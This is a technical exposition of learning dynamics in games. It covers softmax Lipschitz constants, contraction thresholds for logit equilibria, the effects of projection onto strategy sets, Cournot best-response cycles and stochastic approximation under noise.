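*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) plots the logit rule for two actions at $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 2$. If one action pays 5 more than the other, the player chooses it with probability 0.73 at the lower $\beta$ and 0.99995 at the higher. The curve is steepest when the payoffs are equal, where its slope is $\beta/4$. Because this slope is finite for every finite $\beta$, a contraction becomes possible.

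### The softmax Jacobian is a covariance matrix

Differentiating the logit rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial z_b} = \beta\, p_a(\mathbf{1}_{a=b} - p_b), \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad J = \beta\,\big(\mathrm{Diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{a=b}$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise. Raising one action's payoff raises its probability and lowers the others in proportion to their current size. If the payoffs move in a direction $h$, the probability of $a$ changes at rate $\beta p_a(h_a - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ under $p$. For any two vectors $g$ and $h$,

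$$g^{\top} J h = \beta\, \mathrm{Cov}_p(g, h),$$

the covariance of $g_a$ and $h_a$ when $a$ is drawn with probabilities $p$.

The Euclidean norm of $J$ is therefore $\beta$ times the largest variance that the coordinates of a unit vector can have. The variance of a quantity in an interval of length $r$ is at most $r^2/4$. The largest and smallest coordinates of a unit vector differ by at most $\sqrt 2$, so the variance is at most 1/2. It equals 1/2 when $p$ puts probability 1/2 on each of two actions and $h$ is $1/\sqrt2$ on one and $-1/\sqrt2$ on the other. Softmax therefore stretches Euclidean distances by at most $\beta/2$.

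The row sums give the same number, since the absolute entries in row $a$ add up to $2\beta p_a(1-p_a)$, which is at most $\beta/2$. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves the bound $\beta/2$ for every $\ell_p$ norm, including the sup norm and the Euclidean norm, and shows that no smaller constant works in any of them.

Many papers use $\beta$ instead of $\beta/2$. Gao and Pavel derive the larger constant by writing the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, then dropping the second term. Nair lists eight later papers that assume the same constant. Overestimating the slope by a factor of two halves the range of $\beta$ for which the contraction test passes.

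### A threshold for finite games

In a game, each player's payoffs depend on the others' choices, so the operator must compute expected payoffs as well as apply softmax. Let every player $i$ hold an estimate $z_i(a)$ of the payoff of each action $a$. The operator $F$ replaces each estimate with the action's expected payoff when all opponents play their logit responses to their own current estimates. At a fixed point the estimates are correct, and the resulting choice probabilities form a quantal response equilibrium.

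Two numbers summarise the game. Let $\theta$ be the most that a player's payoff can change when a single opponent switches action, and let $\omega$ be the largest sum of the opponents' inverse temperatures that any player faces. With $N$ players who share the same $\beta$, $\omega = (N-1)\beta$. Cominetti and colleagues prove that $F$ is a sup-norm contraction if

$$2\omega\theta < 1,$$

which is also the kind of condition that their convergence theorem for learning requires. Their proof changes the opponents' strategies one at a time. A change in opponent $j$'s strategy moves a player's expected payoff by at most $\theta$ times the sum of the absolute changes in $j$'s probabilities. That sum is at most $2\beta_j$ times the largest change in $j$'s estimates. Adding over the opponents gives the modulus $2\omega\theta$.

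Both steps lose a factor of two, and the covariance formula recovers them. Fix a player, one of the player's actions and an opponent $j$. Let $A_b$ be the player's expected payoff from that action if $j$ plays $b$ and everyone else plays their logit response. Now move $j$'s estimates in a direction $h$ whose coordinates all lie between $-1$ and 1. The player's payoff changes at rate

$$\sum_b A_b\,\beta_j\, p_b (h_b - \bar h) = \beta_j\, \mathrm{Cov}_p(A, h).$$

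The changes in $j$'s probabilities sum to zero, so only the spread of $A$ matters. This spread is at most $\theta$, so the standard deviation of $A$ is at most $\theta/2$. The coordinates of $h$ lie in an interval of length 2, so their standard deviation is at most 1. A covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations, so the rate of change is at most $\beta_j\theta/2$.

The largest rate over all such directions $h$ is the part of the absolute row sum that comes from $j$'s estimates. Adding over the opponents gives a row sum of at most $\omega\theta/2$, so $F$ is a sup-norm contraction with modulus $\omega\theta/2$ whenever

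$$\omega\theta < 2.$$

This allows a $\beta$ four times as large as the original condition does. Cominetti and colleagues also obtain the constant 2, but only for a class of traffic games. The product $\omega\theta$ does not depend on the payoff units, since measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies $\theta$ by 100 and divides every $\beta$ by 100.

Weights extend the condition to players with unequal $\beta$. With two players, the weighted row-sum test requires only that $\beta_1\beta_2\theta^2 < 4$. For $\theta = 1$, one player can react sharply, with $\beta_1 = 8$, if the other has $\beta_2 = 0.4$.

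Logit choice depends only on payoff differences, which allows a sharper bound. Let $\kappa$ be the most that one opponent's switch can change the difference between the payoffs of two of the player's own actions. If we measure the distance between two sets of estimates by the spread of their differences, the same covariance argument gives the modulus $\omega\kappa/4$. Since $\kappa$ is at most $2\theta$, this modulus is never larger than $\omega\theta/2$ and can be much smaller. In a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, $\kappa = 0$, and the players' logit choices settle immediately at any $\beta$. The test based on $\theta$ does not show this because $\theta$ also includes changes that affect both actions equally.

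### The matching game reaches the threshold

In the matching game, $\theta = 1$ and $\omega = \beta$, so the condition is $\beta < 2$. Let $d$ be the probability of left minus the probability of right. If the opponent's difference is $d$, left pays $d$ more than right, and the logit response has the difference $\tanh(\beta d/2)$. This function is increasing, so the two players must have the same $d$ in equilibrium, and

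$$d = \tanh(\beta d/2).$$

The right-hand side has slope $\beta/2$ at $d = 0$ and flattens on both sides. For $\beta \le 2$ it meets the diagonal only at zero, where both players choose evenly. For every $\beta > 2$ there are two more solutions, one in which both players favour left and one in which both favour right. A contraction has at most one fixed point, so a condition of the form $\omega\theta < c$ cannot guarantee a contraction if $c$ is above 2.

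Adding players does not change this. If each of $N$ players receives 1 for every opponent whose choice they match, the symmetric equilibria satisfy $d = \tanh((N-1)\beta d/2)$, and new equilibria appear as soon as $\omega\theta = (N-1)\beta$ exceeds 2.

The two-player game changes quickly once $\beta$ passes the threshold:

| $\beta$ | Equilibria | Slope at the even mixture | Probability of the favoured side in the other equilibria | Slope there |
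|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2.2 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |

At $\beta = 1$, if both players start with $d = 1$, $d$ falls to 0.46, 0.23 and 0.11 over the next three rounds, roughly halving each time. At $\beta = 3$, even a slight initial preference for left leads both players to end up choosing left 93% of the time.

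### The Euclidean threshold

Tongxi Wang's *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (May 2026) derives a Euclidean counterpart for payoffs that are linear in the choice probabilities. In the simplest version, $x$ lists the share of a population choosing each action, the payoffs are $Wx + b$ for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, and the operator is softmax applied to $\beta(Wx+b)$. With the usual softmax constant of 1, the condition for a contraction is $\beta\|W\| < 1$.

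Wang improves on this in two ways. The covariance bound replaces the softmax constant 1 with 1/2. In addition, only part of $W$ can affect the choices. Changes in the shares sum to zero, and softmax ignores any constant added to all payoffs. Let $\Pi$ be the projection that subtracts from a vector its average coordinate. The operator is then a contraction with modulus $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\Pi W \Pi\|$, so the condition becomes

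$$\beta\,\|\Pi W \Pi\| < 2.$$

The projection can matter much more than the factor of two. Suppose a population chooses between two actions, and each action pays 10 plus the share of people who choose it. Then $W$ has 11 on the diagonal and 10 elsewhere, and its norm is 21, so the customary condition allows only $\beta < 1/21$. Projection removes the irrelevant 10 and leaves a norm of 1, so the new condition allows $\beta < 2$. This is the true limit, because the equilibrium condition is again $d = \tanh(\beta d/2)$.

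With several players or populations, the projection acts on each one's probabilities separately, and the constant is still 2. The Euclidean condition can be much weaker than one based on sums of absolute influences. Wang constructs an example with $m$ populations whose influences have mixed signs, where the Euclidean condition holds but the absolute-sum condition fails by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. However, the $\omega\theta$ condition also covers games with three or more players in which payoffs depend on products of several opponents' probabilities.

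### Uniqueness above the threshold

Some games have only one quantal response equilibrium at every $\beta$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* proves this for networks of two-player games whose payoffs sum to zero overall. In the two-player case, suppose that $p$ and $q$ are both equilibria. Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives, for each player $i$ and action $a$,

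$$\tfrac1\beta\big(\log p_i(a) - \log q_i(a)\big) = u_i(a, p_{-i}) - u_i(a, q_{-i}) + \text{constant}.$$

We multiply both sides by $p_i(a) - q_i(a)$ and add over actions and players. The constants vanish because probabilities sum to one. The right-hand side becomes a combination of the players' total payoffs at four profiles, and these totals are all zero. Every term on the left is positive unless $p_i(a) = q_i(a)$, because the logarithm is increasing. So $p$ and $q$ must be equal.

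The iteration can fail to converge even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose the members of a population choose between two restaurants and each prefers the less crowded one, so that $W$ is minus the identity matrix. Wang shows that the equilibrium is unique at every $\beta$ for symmetric matrices whose projection has no positive eigenvalue, such as this one. But full replacement turns a difference $d$ between the shares into $-\tanh(\beta d/2)$. At $\beta = 3$, any uneven start leads the population to alternate, with 93% choosing a given restaurant one night and 7% choosing it the next. In this example, the iteration stops converging once $\beta$ exceeds 2, which is also the contraction threshold.

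### Sharper choice can restore a local contraction

In the matching game, the slope at the even mixture grows with $\beta$, while the slope at the two coordinated equilibria falls towards zero. The logit slope is $\beta$ times a variance, which is tiny when a player almost always chooses the same action. At the coordinated equilibria, the probability of the inferior action shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows, which outweighs the linear factor $\beta$.

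Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, proves a general version of this for agents on a network, such as language models trained on different people's preferences. In one of the processes analysed, each agent has a fixed reference distribution over responses. Every round, it reweights this reference by a logit factor that favours responses likely to beat its neighbours' current ones. If every agent's $\beta$ is below 2 (in the paper's terms, every temperature $1/\beta$ is above 1/2), the process is a global contraction with modulus $\beta/2$ for the largest $\beta$.

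Lower temperatures remove this guarantee, but Vojnović finds another one near strict equilibria. At a strict equilibrium with margin $\delta$, each agent's response is better than every alternative by at least $\delta$. When $\beta$ is large enough, a small region around the equilibrium maps into itself, and the process is a contraction there with modulus

$$4(n-1)M\beta\, e^{-\delta\beta/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $M$ measures how uneven the reference distributions are, with $M = 1$ if they are uniform. The modulus goes to zero as $\beta$ grows, so convergence within the region becomes faster. But each strict equilibrium has its own region, and the starting point can decide which one the agents reach.

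The bound is conservative. In one of Vojnović's examples, two agents have opposite cyclic preferences over three responses. This example has three strict equilibria with margin 2/5, and the formula falls below 1 only at about $\beta = 27$. Neither guarantee covers values of $\beta$ between 2 and 27.

Learning can fail in an intermediate range of this kind. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, starts with uniform choice at $\beta = 0$ and raises $\beta$ gradually while the logit iteration stays locally stable. One test case is a symmetric two-player game with four actions. The first three resemble rock-paper-scissors, and the only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose the fourth. If the equilibrium action beats the best alternative by 0.3, the iteration is stable up to $\beta = 2.62$, unstable up to 7.24, and stable again above that. With a margin of only 0.1, the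 unstable range runs from 2.42 to 29. The smaller margin delays the return to stability, as the exponential in Vojnović's bound suggests. In both versions $\theta = 2$, so the $\omega\theta$ condition guarantees a global contraction only for $\beta < 1$.

### The distance from Nash equilibrium

Randomness that makes the operator a contraction also moves its fixed point. The entropy formula limits how much payoff a logit player gives up. The best pure action earns the maximum payoff and has zero entropy. The logit choice does at least as well once its entropy, divided by $\beta$, is counted. The entropy of $n$ probabilities is at most $\log n$, so

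$$\text{payoff lost} \le \frac{\log n}{\beta}.$$

At a quantal response equilibrium, a player with $n$ actions can gain at most $(\log n)/\beta$ by switching strategy. For two actions, this bound is about $0.69/\beta$, while the largest possible gain is about $0.28/\beta$.

The contraction condition requires a small $\beta$, which loosens this bound. With $N$ players who share the same $\beta$, the condition $\omega\theta < 2$ means that $\beta$ is below $2/((N-1)\theta)$, so the bound on the loss exceeds $\tfrac12(N-1)\theta\log n$. It grows with the number of players unless each player's influence on the others shrinks accordingly. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) finds the same conflict in a family of continuous-time learning rules, where lowering the temperature tightens the bound on the loss but eventually violates the paper's sufficient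 condition for local stability.

How far noise moves the equilibrium depends on the game. In the matching game, the even mixture is both a Nash equilibrium and a quantal response equilibrium at every $\beta$, so noise does not move it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both players defect in the only Nash equilibrium, but at $\beta = 1$ each cooperates with probability 0.27. In Compte's four-action game with a margin of 0.3, players who raise $\beta$ until the iteration becomes unstable choose the equilibrium action only 34% of the time.

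The shift is a defect if the goal is to compute a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be if the goal is to describe how people play, since they often do not play Nash equilibria either. In the centipede game, two players alternate, and on each turn a player either ends the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot or passes. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes immediately, but Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10% do so in laboratory experiments. Compte's version has 100 possible exit dates and gives 70% of the pot to whoever exits first. As $\beta$ gradually rises, the iteration stays stable only up to $\beta = 0.3$, where the most profitable exit date is 42. It then cycles until $\beta$ reaches about 30, where the most profitable exit date settles at 2.

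## Projection onto compact strategy sets

Banach's theorem requires an operator that maps its space into itself. Best response and logit response meet this requirement because they always return feasible strategies. Damped iteration also meets it if the strategy set $X$ is convex and $F(x)$ is feasible, because $x + \alpha(F(x) - x)$ then lies on the segment between two feasible points. With noise, the iterates still stay in $X$ as long as each noisy observation of $F(x)$ is feasible, such as a pure action drawn from a mixed strategy.

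A gradient step can move a player's strategy outside the strategy set. In a finite game, a player's payoff gradient is the list of expected payoffs of the player's actions. If two actions have expected payoffs 3 and 1, and the player chooses the first with probability 0.9, a gradient step of size 0.2 turns (0.9, 0.1) into (1.5, 0.3), which is not a probability vector. Euclidean projection replaces it with the nearest point of the simplex, the set of all probability vectors. The projection subtracts the same number from every coordinate and sets any negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the coordinates sum to 1. Here the number is 0.5, and the result is (1, 0).

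Projection onto a fixed bounded set is also the standard way to keep noisy iterates from diverging (Borowski and Miasojedow, 2025, *Convergence of projected stochastic approximation algorithm*). It does not bound the noise itself, so Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026, *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*) still need a separate assumption about the size of the noise before projection. A damped iteration may not need projection. *Concentration and Mean-Square Bounds for Contractive Stochastic Approximation* (2026) derives error bounds for the unprojected process when $F$ is a contraction in any norm.

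### Pairings that preserve a contraction

Euclidean projection onto a closed convex set never increases Euclidean distance. Let $a$ and $b$ be the projections of two points $y$ and $z$. The direction from $a$ to $y$ must make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from $a$ to $b$. Otherwise, a small move from $a$ towards $b$ would stay in the set and come closer to $y$. The same holds at $b$, so

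$$(y-a)\cdot(b-a) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (z-b)\cdot(a-b) \le 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\|a-b\|^2 \le (a-b)\cdot(y-z) \le \|a-b\|\,\|y-z\|,$$

and therefore $\|a-b\| \le \|y-z\|$.

If $F$ is a Euclidean contraction with modulus $q$, then $F$ followed by projection also has modulus at most $q$. Singh and colleagues show that the damped step keeps its modulus of $1-\alpha(1-q)$ after projection. The Euclidean bound for gradient play in strongly monotone games holds after projection for the same reason. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues apply this to noisy gradients in *Invariance and Concentration Properties of Gradient-based Learning in Games*. If two copies of the process start at different points and receive the same shocks, the expected distance between them shrinks.

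In the sup norm, projection is safe when the strategy set is a box, meaning that each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. Projection onto a box clips each coordinate separately. Clipping two numbers to the same interval never moves them further apart, so the largest coordinate difference, weighted or unweighted, cannot grow. The row-sum test therefore still applies after clipping in games where each player chooses a price or quantity from an interval.

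*Bounded Local Generator Classes for Deterministic State Evolution* (2026) projects each component of a system separately in Euclidean distance and measures the overall distance by the component that differs most. When each component is one player's mixed strategy in a game, projecting each player's strategy onto that player's simplex does not increase the largest Euclidean distance between any player's old and new strategies.

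### The simplex and the sup norm

Projection onto a simplex can increase sup-norm distance. The simplex with $n$ actions lies in the plane where the coordinates sum to 1. Projection onto this plane subtracts from a difference vector $h$ its average coordinate. If $h = (1, -1, \ldots, -1)$, the average is $-(n-2)/n$, so the first coordinate grows from 1 to

$$1 + \frac{n-2}{n} = 2 - \frac2n.$$

Orthogonal projection onto the hyperplane where the probabilities of $n$ actions sum to one can increase the maximum-norm distance between two points by a factor of at most $2 - 2/n$. This bound holds because the absolute entries in each row of the projection matrix sum to $(1 - 1/n) + (n-1)/n = 2 - 2/n$. The factor is 1 for two actions, 4/3 for three and 1.8 for ten.

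No other linear projection onto the same plane has a smaller stretch factor than the Euclidean projection, because averaging any such projection over all orderings of the coordinates gives the Euclidean one, and averaging cannot increase the factor. *Hyperplanes of finite-dimensional normed spaces with the maximal relative projection constant* (2014) uses a theorem that, for any norm, every such plane has a projection with a factor of at most $2 - 2/n$. The simplex plane with the sup norm reaches this bound, so no other pairing of plane and norm is worse.

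This stretching can turn a contraction into a map with several fixed points. Let $T(x) = c + 0.9\,Ax$, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \left(\tfrac1{30}, \tfrac{19}{30}, \tfrac{19}{30}\right).$$

Every absolute row sum of $0.9A$ is 0.9, so $T$ is a sup-norm contraction on all of three-dimensional space. Its only fixed point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), since $1/30 + 0.3$ and $19/30 - 0.3$ both equal 1/3.

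This point lies inside the simplex, but $T$ takes every other starting point with $x_1 \ne 1/3$ out of it. The coordinates of $T(x)$ sum to $1.3 - 0.9x_1$, so projection onto the plane subtracts $0.1 - 0.3x_1$ from each. As long as no coordinate becomes negative, the new first coordinate is

$$\left(\tfrac1{30} + 0.9x_1\right) - (0.1 - 0.3x_1) = 1.2x_1 - \tfrac1{15}.$$

Any deviation of $x_1$ from 1/3 therefore grows by a factor of $0.9 \times 4/3 = 1.2$ per round. After 26 rounds, $x_1$ reaches 1 if it started at 0.34 and 0 if it started at 0.33.

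The process stops at these extremes because they are fixed points too:

| Point $x$ | $T(x)$ | Amount subtracted | Projection of $T(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (28/30, −8/30, −8/30) | −2/30 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/30, 19/30, 19/30) | 4/30 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

In the first row, subtracting $-2/30$ raises the first coordinate to 1 and leaves the other two negative, so they become zero. In the second row, subtracting $4/30$ lowers the last two coordinates to 1/2 and makes the first negative, so it becomes zero.

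Even if the players move only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to $T(x)$ before projecting, the deviation grows by a factor of $1 + 0.2\alpha$.

The example is also a game in which a population divides itself among three actions whose payoffs are the coordinates of $v(x) = T(x) - x$. Projecting $T(x)$ is then a gradient step of size 1, and all three fixed points are equilibria. The Jacobian of $v$ is diagonally dominant with margin 0.1, since the diagonal entries have sizes 0.1, 1 and 1, and the other entries in their rows sum to 0, 0.9 and 0.9. Diagonal dominance makes an unprojected gradient step a contraction, but it does not guarantee a unique equilibrium on a simplex.

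### Choosing a compatible norm or space

A sup-norm contraction remains a contraction after projection if its factor $q$ is small enough. The full projection onto the simplex also sets some coordinates to zero, but it acts on the remaining $k$ coordinates like a projection with $k$ actions. With $n$ actions, it therefore increases sup-norm distances by a factor of at most $2 - 2/n$, so the projected map is a contraction if $q(2 - 2/n) < 1$. For three actions, this condition is $q < 3/4$. Since $2 - 2/n$ is always below 2, $q \le 1/2$ is enough for any number of actions.

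One remedy for larger $q$ is to prove the contraction directly in the Euclidean norm. The map $T$ is not a contraction in this norm, because changing $x_1$ by 1 moves $T(x)$ by a Euclidean distance of $0.9\sqrt3 \approx 1.56$.

Replacing the Euclidean projection with the nearest point in another norm does not work in general. *Contraction-Aligned Analysis of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization with Weighted Lp-Norm* (Yang, Lim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem about normed spaces of dimension three or more. Unless the norm comes from an inner product, as the Euclidean norm does, the nearest-point map onto some closed convex set increases the distance between some points. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where the operator that updates estimates of future reward is a sup-norm contraction. Many algorithms then fit the result to a limited family of functions by least squares, which is a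 Euclidean projection, and the combined map may not be a contraction.

Another remedy is to iterate on payoff estimates, as in the logit operator of the previous section. The estimates need not sum to a fixed value, and a damped update averages an old estimate with a payoff, so the new estimate stays within the range of possible payoffs. Softmax then converts the estimates to probabilities without any projection. The condition $\omega\theta < 2$ already accounts for softmax, so it applies unchanged.

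*A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) describes a broader family of rules in which players update an unconstrained vector of scores and then map it to feasible strategies. In many of these rules, the scores add up past payoffs instead of averaging them. These scores can grow without limit while the strategies stay in the simplex, so the contraction argument for payoff estimates does not apply to them.

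### Cournot firms that cannot produce negative amounts

A compact strategy set keeps learning bounded, but it does not make it converge. With four Cournot firms, free production and price $1 - \sum_j x_j$, simultaneous best response multiplies the average error by $-3/2$ each round. If output cannot be negative, firm $i$ produces

$$\max\Big(0,\ \tfrac12\big(1 - \textstyle\sum_{j\ne i} x_j\big)\Big).$$

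If all four firms produce nothing, each responds by producing 1/2 in the next round. Each firm's rivals then produce 3/2 in total, so its unconstrained best response is $-1/4$, which is projected to 0. The firms alternate between 0 and 1/2 forever, although the equilibrium output is 0.2 each. When each firm produces 1/2, total output is 2, twice what buyers would take at a price of zero.

The firms can still end up in this cycle if they start close to equilibrium. If each firm starts at 0.21, the swings grow until each produces 0.456 in the eighth round and 0 in the ninth. From then on they follow the cycle exactly. The constraint is inactive near the equilibrium, so it cannot stop the swings from growing there.

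Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, prove that with more than four identical firms, almost every starting point leads to this cycle. The exceptions are starting points where total output equals its equilibrium value. From these points, total output stays constant while the differences between firms' outputs halve each round.

Unequal costs produce other outcomes. In one example from Cánovas and colleagues, three firms have marginal cost 0.5 and a fourth has 0.2. Starting from zero, the outputs approach a cycle between (0, 0, 0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), so the lowest-cost firm never leaves the market. If the first three firms have marginal cost 0.8 instead, they stop producing permanently, and the fourth settles at the monopoly output of 0.4. In another example, with five firms, the lowest-cost firm starts at an output between 0 and 0.2 and the others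 start at zero. Each initial output in that range gives a different two-round cycle.

Firms that notice the cycle might try to anticipate it. Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, supposes that they respond to outputs from two rounds earlier because they expect those outputs to recur. Even and odd rounds then follow separate processes, each with a two-step cycle, so the whole pattern repeats every four rounds. If the firms adapt to a four-round cycle, the pattern repeats every eight rounds instead. The equilibrium is the only repeating pattern they can predict correctly.

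### Noise at the boundary

Projection can also bias a noisy process when the projected operator is a contraction. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and let $F(x) = 0$ for every $x$, so the modulus is 0. Each round, the player observes the target with a shock $\xi_t$ of $+1$ or $-1$, equally likely, moves a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way to that observation, and clips the result:

$$x_{t+1} = \min\big(1, \max(0, (1-\alpha)x_t + \alpha\xi_t)\big).$$

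When $x = 0$, a positive shock raises $x$ to $\alpha$, but a negative shock has no effect because $x$ is clipped at zero. The long-run mean of $x$ is therefore positive, even though the shocks average zero before clipping.

Without clipping, and with a small $\alpha$, the long-run distribution would be close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\alpha/2$. Clipping leaves approximately the positive half of this bell curve, whose mean is

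$$\sqrt{\alpha/\pi}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$ this is about 0.056, more than five times the step size. The bias scales with the square root of the step size, so reducing it tenfold requires steps 100 times smaller.

*Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) finds the same square-root scaling of the bias for operators with a kink at their fixed point. For smooth operators, the bias is proportional to $\alpha$. Here the target lies exactly on the boundary, where clipping introduces a kink.

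If the target lies well inside the set, small steps rarely reach the boundary. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022) shows that the boundary then does not affect the limiting behaviour near the target. *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize* (2024) finds that projection onto a ball adds only a higher-order term to the bias.

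Every pure strategy in a finite game lies on the boundary of the simplex, where this bias can arise. At a strict equilibrium, however, every unused action has a strictly lower payoff, so the gradient keeps pushing against the boundary. This push reduces the bias to order $\alpha$, and removes it entirely if the shocks are always too small to overcome the push. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that projection-based learning can reach strict equilibria in a finite number of steps.

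### False rest points

The constraints so far came from the game itself, since probabilities and output cannot be negative. Adding a bound only to keep the iterates under control may change where learning stops. The fixed point $x^*$ of $F$ remains a fixed point after projection if it lies in the chosen set. Otherwise, the process either converges to a different point or does not converge.

In the Cournot duopoly, both firms produce 1/3 in equilibrium. A learning algorithm might limit firm 1 to outputs of at most 0.2, even though the firm could produce more. Firm 2's best response to 0.2 is 0.4, and firm 1's best response to 0.4 is 0.3, which the algorithm clips to 0.2. Learning therefore stops at (0.2, 0.4), a false rest point where firm 1 could earn more by producing more and firm 2 produces more than its equilibrium output. The clipped map is still a contraction with modulus 1/2, so learning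 converges to this point instead of the equilibrium from every feasible starting point.

The contraction does limit the error. Let $\hat x$ be the fixed point after projection, and suppose that projection does not increase distances in the chosen norm. Since $\Pi_X(x^*) = \Pi_X(F(x^*))$, the distance from $\hat x$ to $\Pi_X(x^*)$ is at most $q\,\|\hat x - x^*\|$. The triangle inequality then gives

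$$\|\hat x - x^*\| \le \frac{\|\Pi_X(x^*) - x^*\|}{1-q}.$$

In the duopoly, the equilibrium lies outside the permitted range by 0.133 in the sup norm. The error bound is 0.267, and the actual error is 0.133.

Projection can create false rest points even when the strategy set contains the equilibrium, if convergence without the limits depended on something weaker than a contraction in a norm compatible with the projection. In Hefti's three-player example, simultaneous best response converges from everywhere when strategies are unbounded. Clipping the first two players' deviations from equilibrium, $d_1$ and $d_2$, to $[-1, 1]$ and the third player's, $d_3$, to $[-0.1, 0.1]$ creates a false rest point at $(0.8, 1, 0.1)$. The best responses there, $d_2 - 2d_3$, $2.5\,(d_1 - d_3)$ and $4d_1 - 2d_2$, are 0.8, 1.75 and 1.2, and clipping returns them to $(0.8, 1, 0.1)$. Learning that starts nearby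 stops at this point, although the true equilibrium is at the centre of the box. The game fails the weighted row-sum test, which would have ruled out false rest points because clipping preserves contractions in weighted sup norms.

The same issue arises with small steps. *Quantitative Convergence Analysis of Projected Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-Convex Losses* (Zheng and Lamperski, 2025) approximates projected gradient steps by a differential equation that removes any motion out of the set. For damped iteration, the corresponding equation is the mean dynamics with outward motion removed. Its rest points are the points where $F(x) = x$ and the boundary points where $F(x) - x$ points straight out of the set. Borowski and Miasojedow prove that, under suitable stability conditions, stochastic approximation projected onto a box converges to rest points of its projected differential equation,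 which fills a gap in the proof in Kushner and Yin's standard textbook. The limit may still be a false rest point, meaning a boundary point where $F(x) \neq x$.

Strong monotonicity prevents false rest points if the set contains the point $x^*$ where all payoff gradients are zero. At every other point in the set, it requires the gradients to point towards $x^*$ on balance, which is impossible at a rest point. *Weak Convergence Properties of Constrained Emphatic Temporal-difference Learning* (2015) uses a similar property in reinforcement learning to show that a large enough ball has no rest point except the true one.

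The location of the equilibrium is usually unknown in advance, so it may be unclear how large the set must be. *Markovian stochastic approximation with expanding projections* (2011) avoids fixing the size by projecting onto a sequence of growing sets.

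## From contraction to convergence under noise

Players rarely observe $F$ exactly. In the Cournot duopoly, suppose each firm infers its rival's output from the market price, and a random shock $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 shifts the price every round. Each firm then calculates its best response as the true one plus $\varepsilon/2$. If both firms start with equal outputs and always switch fully to the calculated response, their outputs keep fluctuating around 1/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If they move only a fraction $1/k$ of the way in round $k$, the standard deviation falls to about 0.001 after 1,000 rounds.

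The second procedure is a stochastic approximation, a method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951. Let $x_k$ be the strategies or payoff estimates after $k$ updates. Then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha_k\big(F(x_k) + w_k - x_k\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the noise in the observation of $F(x_k)$ and $\alpha_k$ is the step size.

### Assumptions on the noise and the steps

The noise $w_k$ must be unbiased, meaning that it has mean zero given everything that happened before. This can fail even when the players' observations are unbiased. Suppose a logit player with $\beta = 2$ compares two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, but observes a difference of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The correct logit response chooses the better action with probability 0.88. The responses to the two observations choose it with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. If the player updates payoff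 estimates instead of probabilities, the noise enters before the softmax and stays unbiased.

The noise must also not grow too fast. Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes*, require its expected squared size, given the past, to be at most $A + B\|x_k\|^2$ for some constants $A$ and $B$. In a finite game with bounded payoffs, sampled payoffs have bounded noise, so $B$ can be zero.

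The classical conditions on the steps are

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty.$$

If the steps have a finite sum, learning may stop short of the fixed point. With $F = 0$, no noise and steps $1/4, 1/9, 1/16, \ldots$, half of the initial error remains. The condition on the squares limits the noise, since a shock $w_k$ adds variance proportional to $\alpha_k^2$. Steps of $1/k^z$ meet both conditions when $z$ is above 1/2 and at most 1.

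### The differential-equation method

The oldest way to prove convergence compares the noisy process with the mean dynamics $dx/dt = F(x) - x$. It places $x_k$ at time $\alpha_0 + \cdots + \alpha_{k-1}$ and connects successive points with straight lines. Later steps are small, so a time interval of fixed length contains many of them. The shocks within the interval largely cancel, because their total variance is proportional to the sum of the squared steps, which goes to zero. The path therefore follows a solution of the differential equation more and more closely.

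A contraction makes $x^*$ globally attracting for this equation. Over a short time $h$, a solution moves from $x$ to approximately $(1-h)x + hF(x)$, which is a damped step and shrinks the distance to $x^*$ by a factor of at most $1 - h(1-q)$. Repeating this over many short intervals gives

$$\|x(t) - x^*\| \le e^{-(1-q)t}\,\|x(0) - x^*\|.$$

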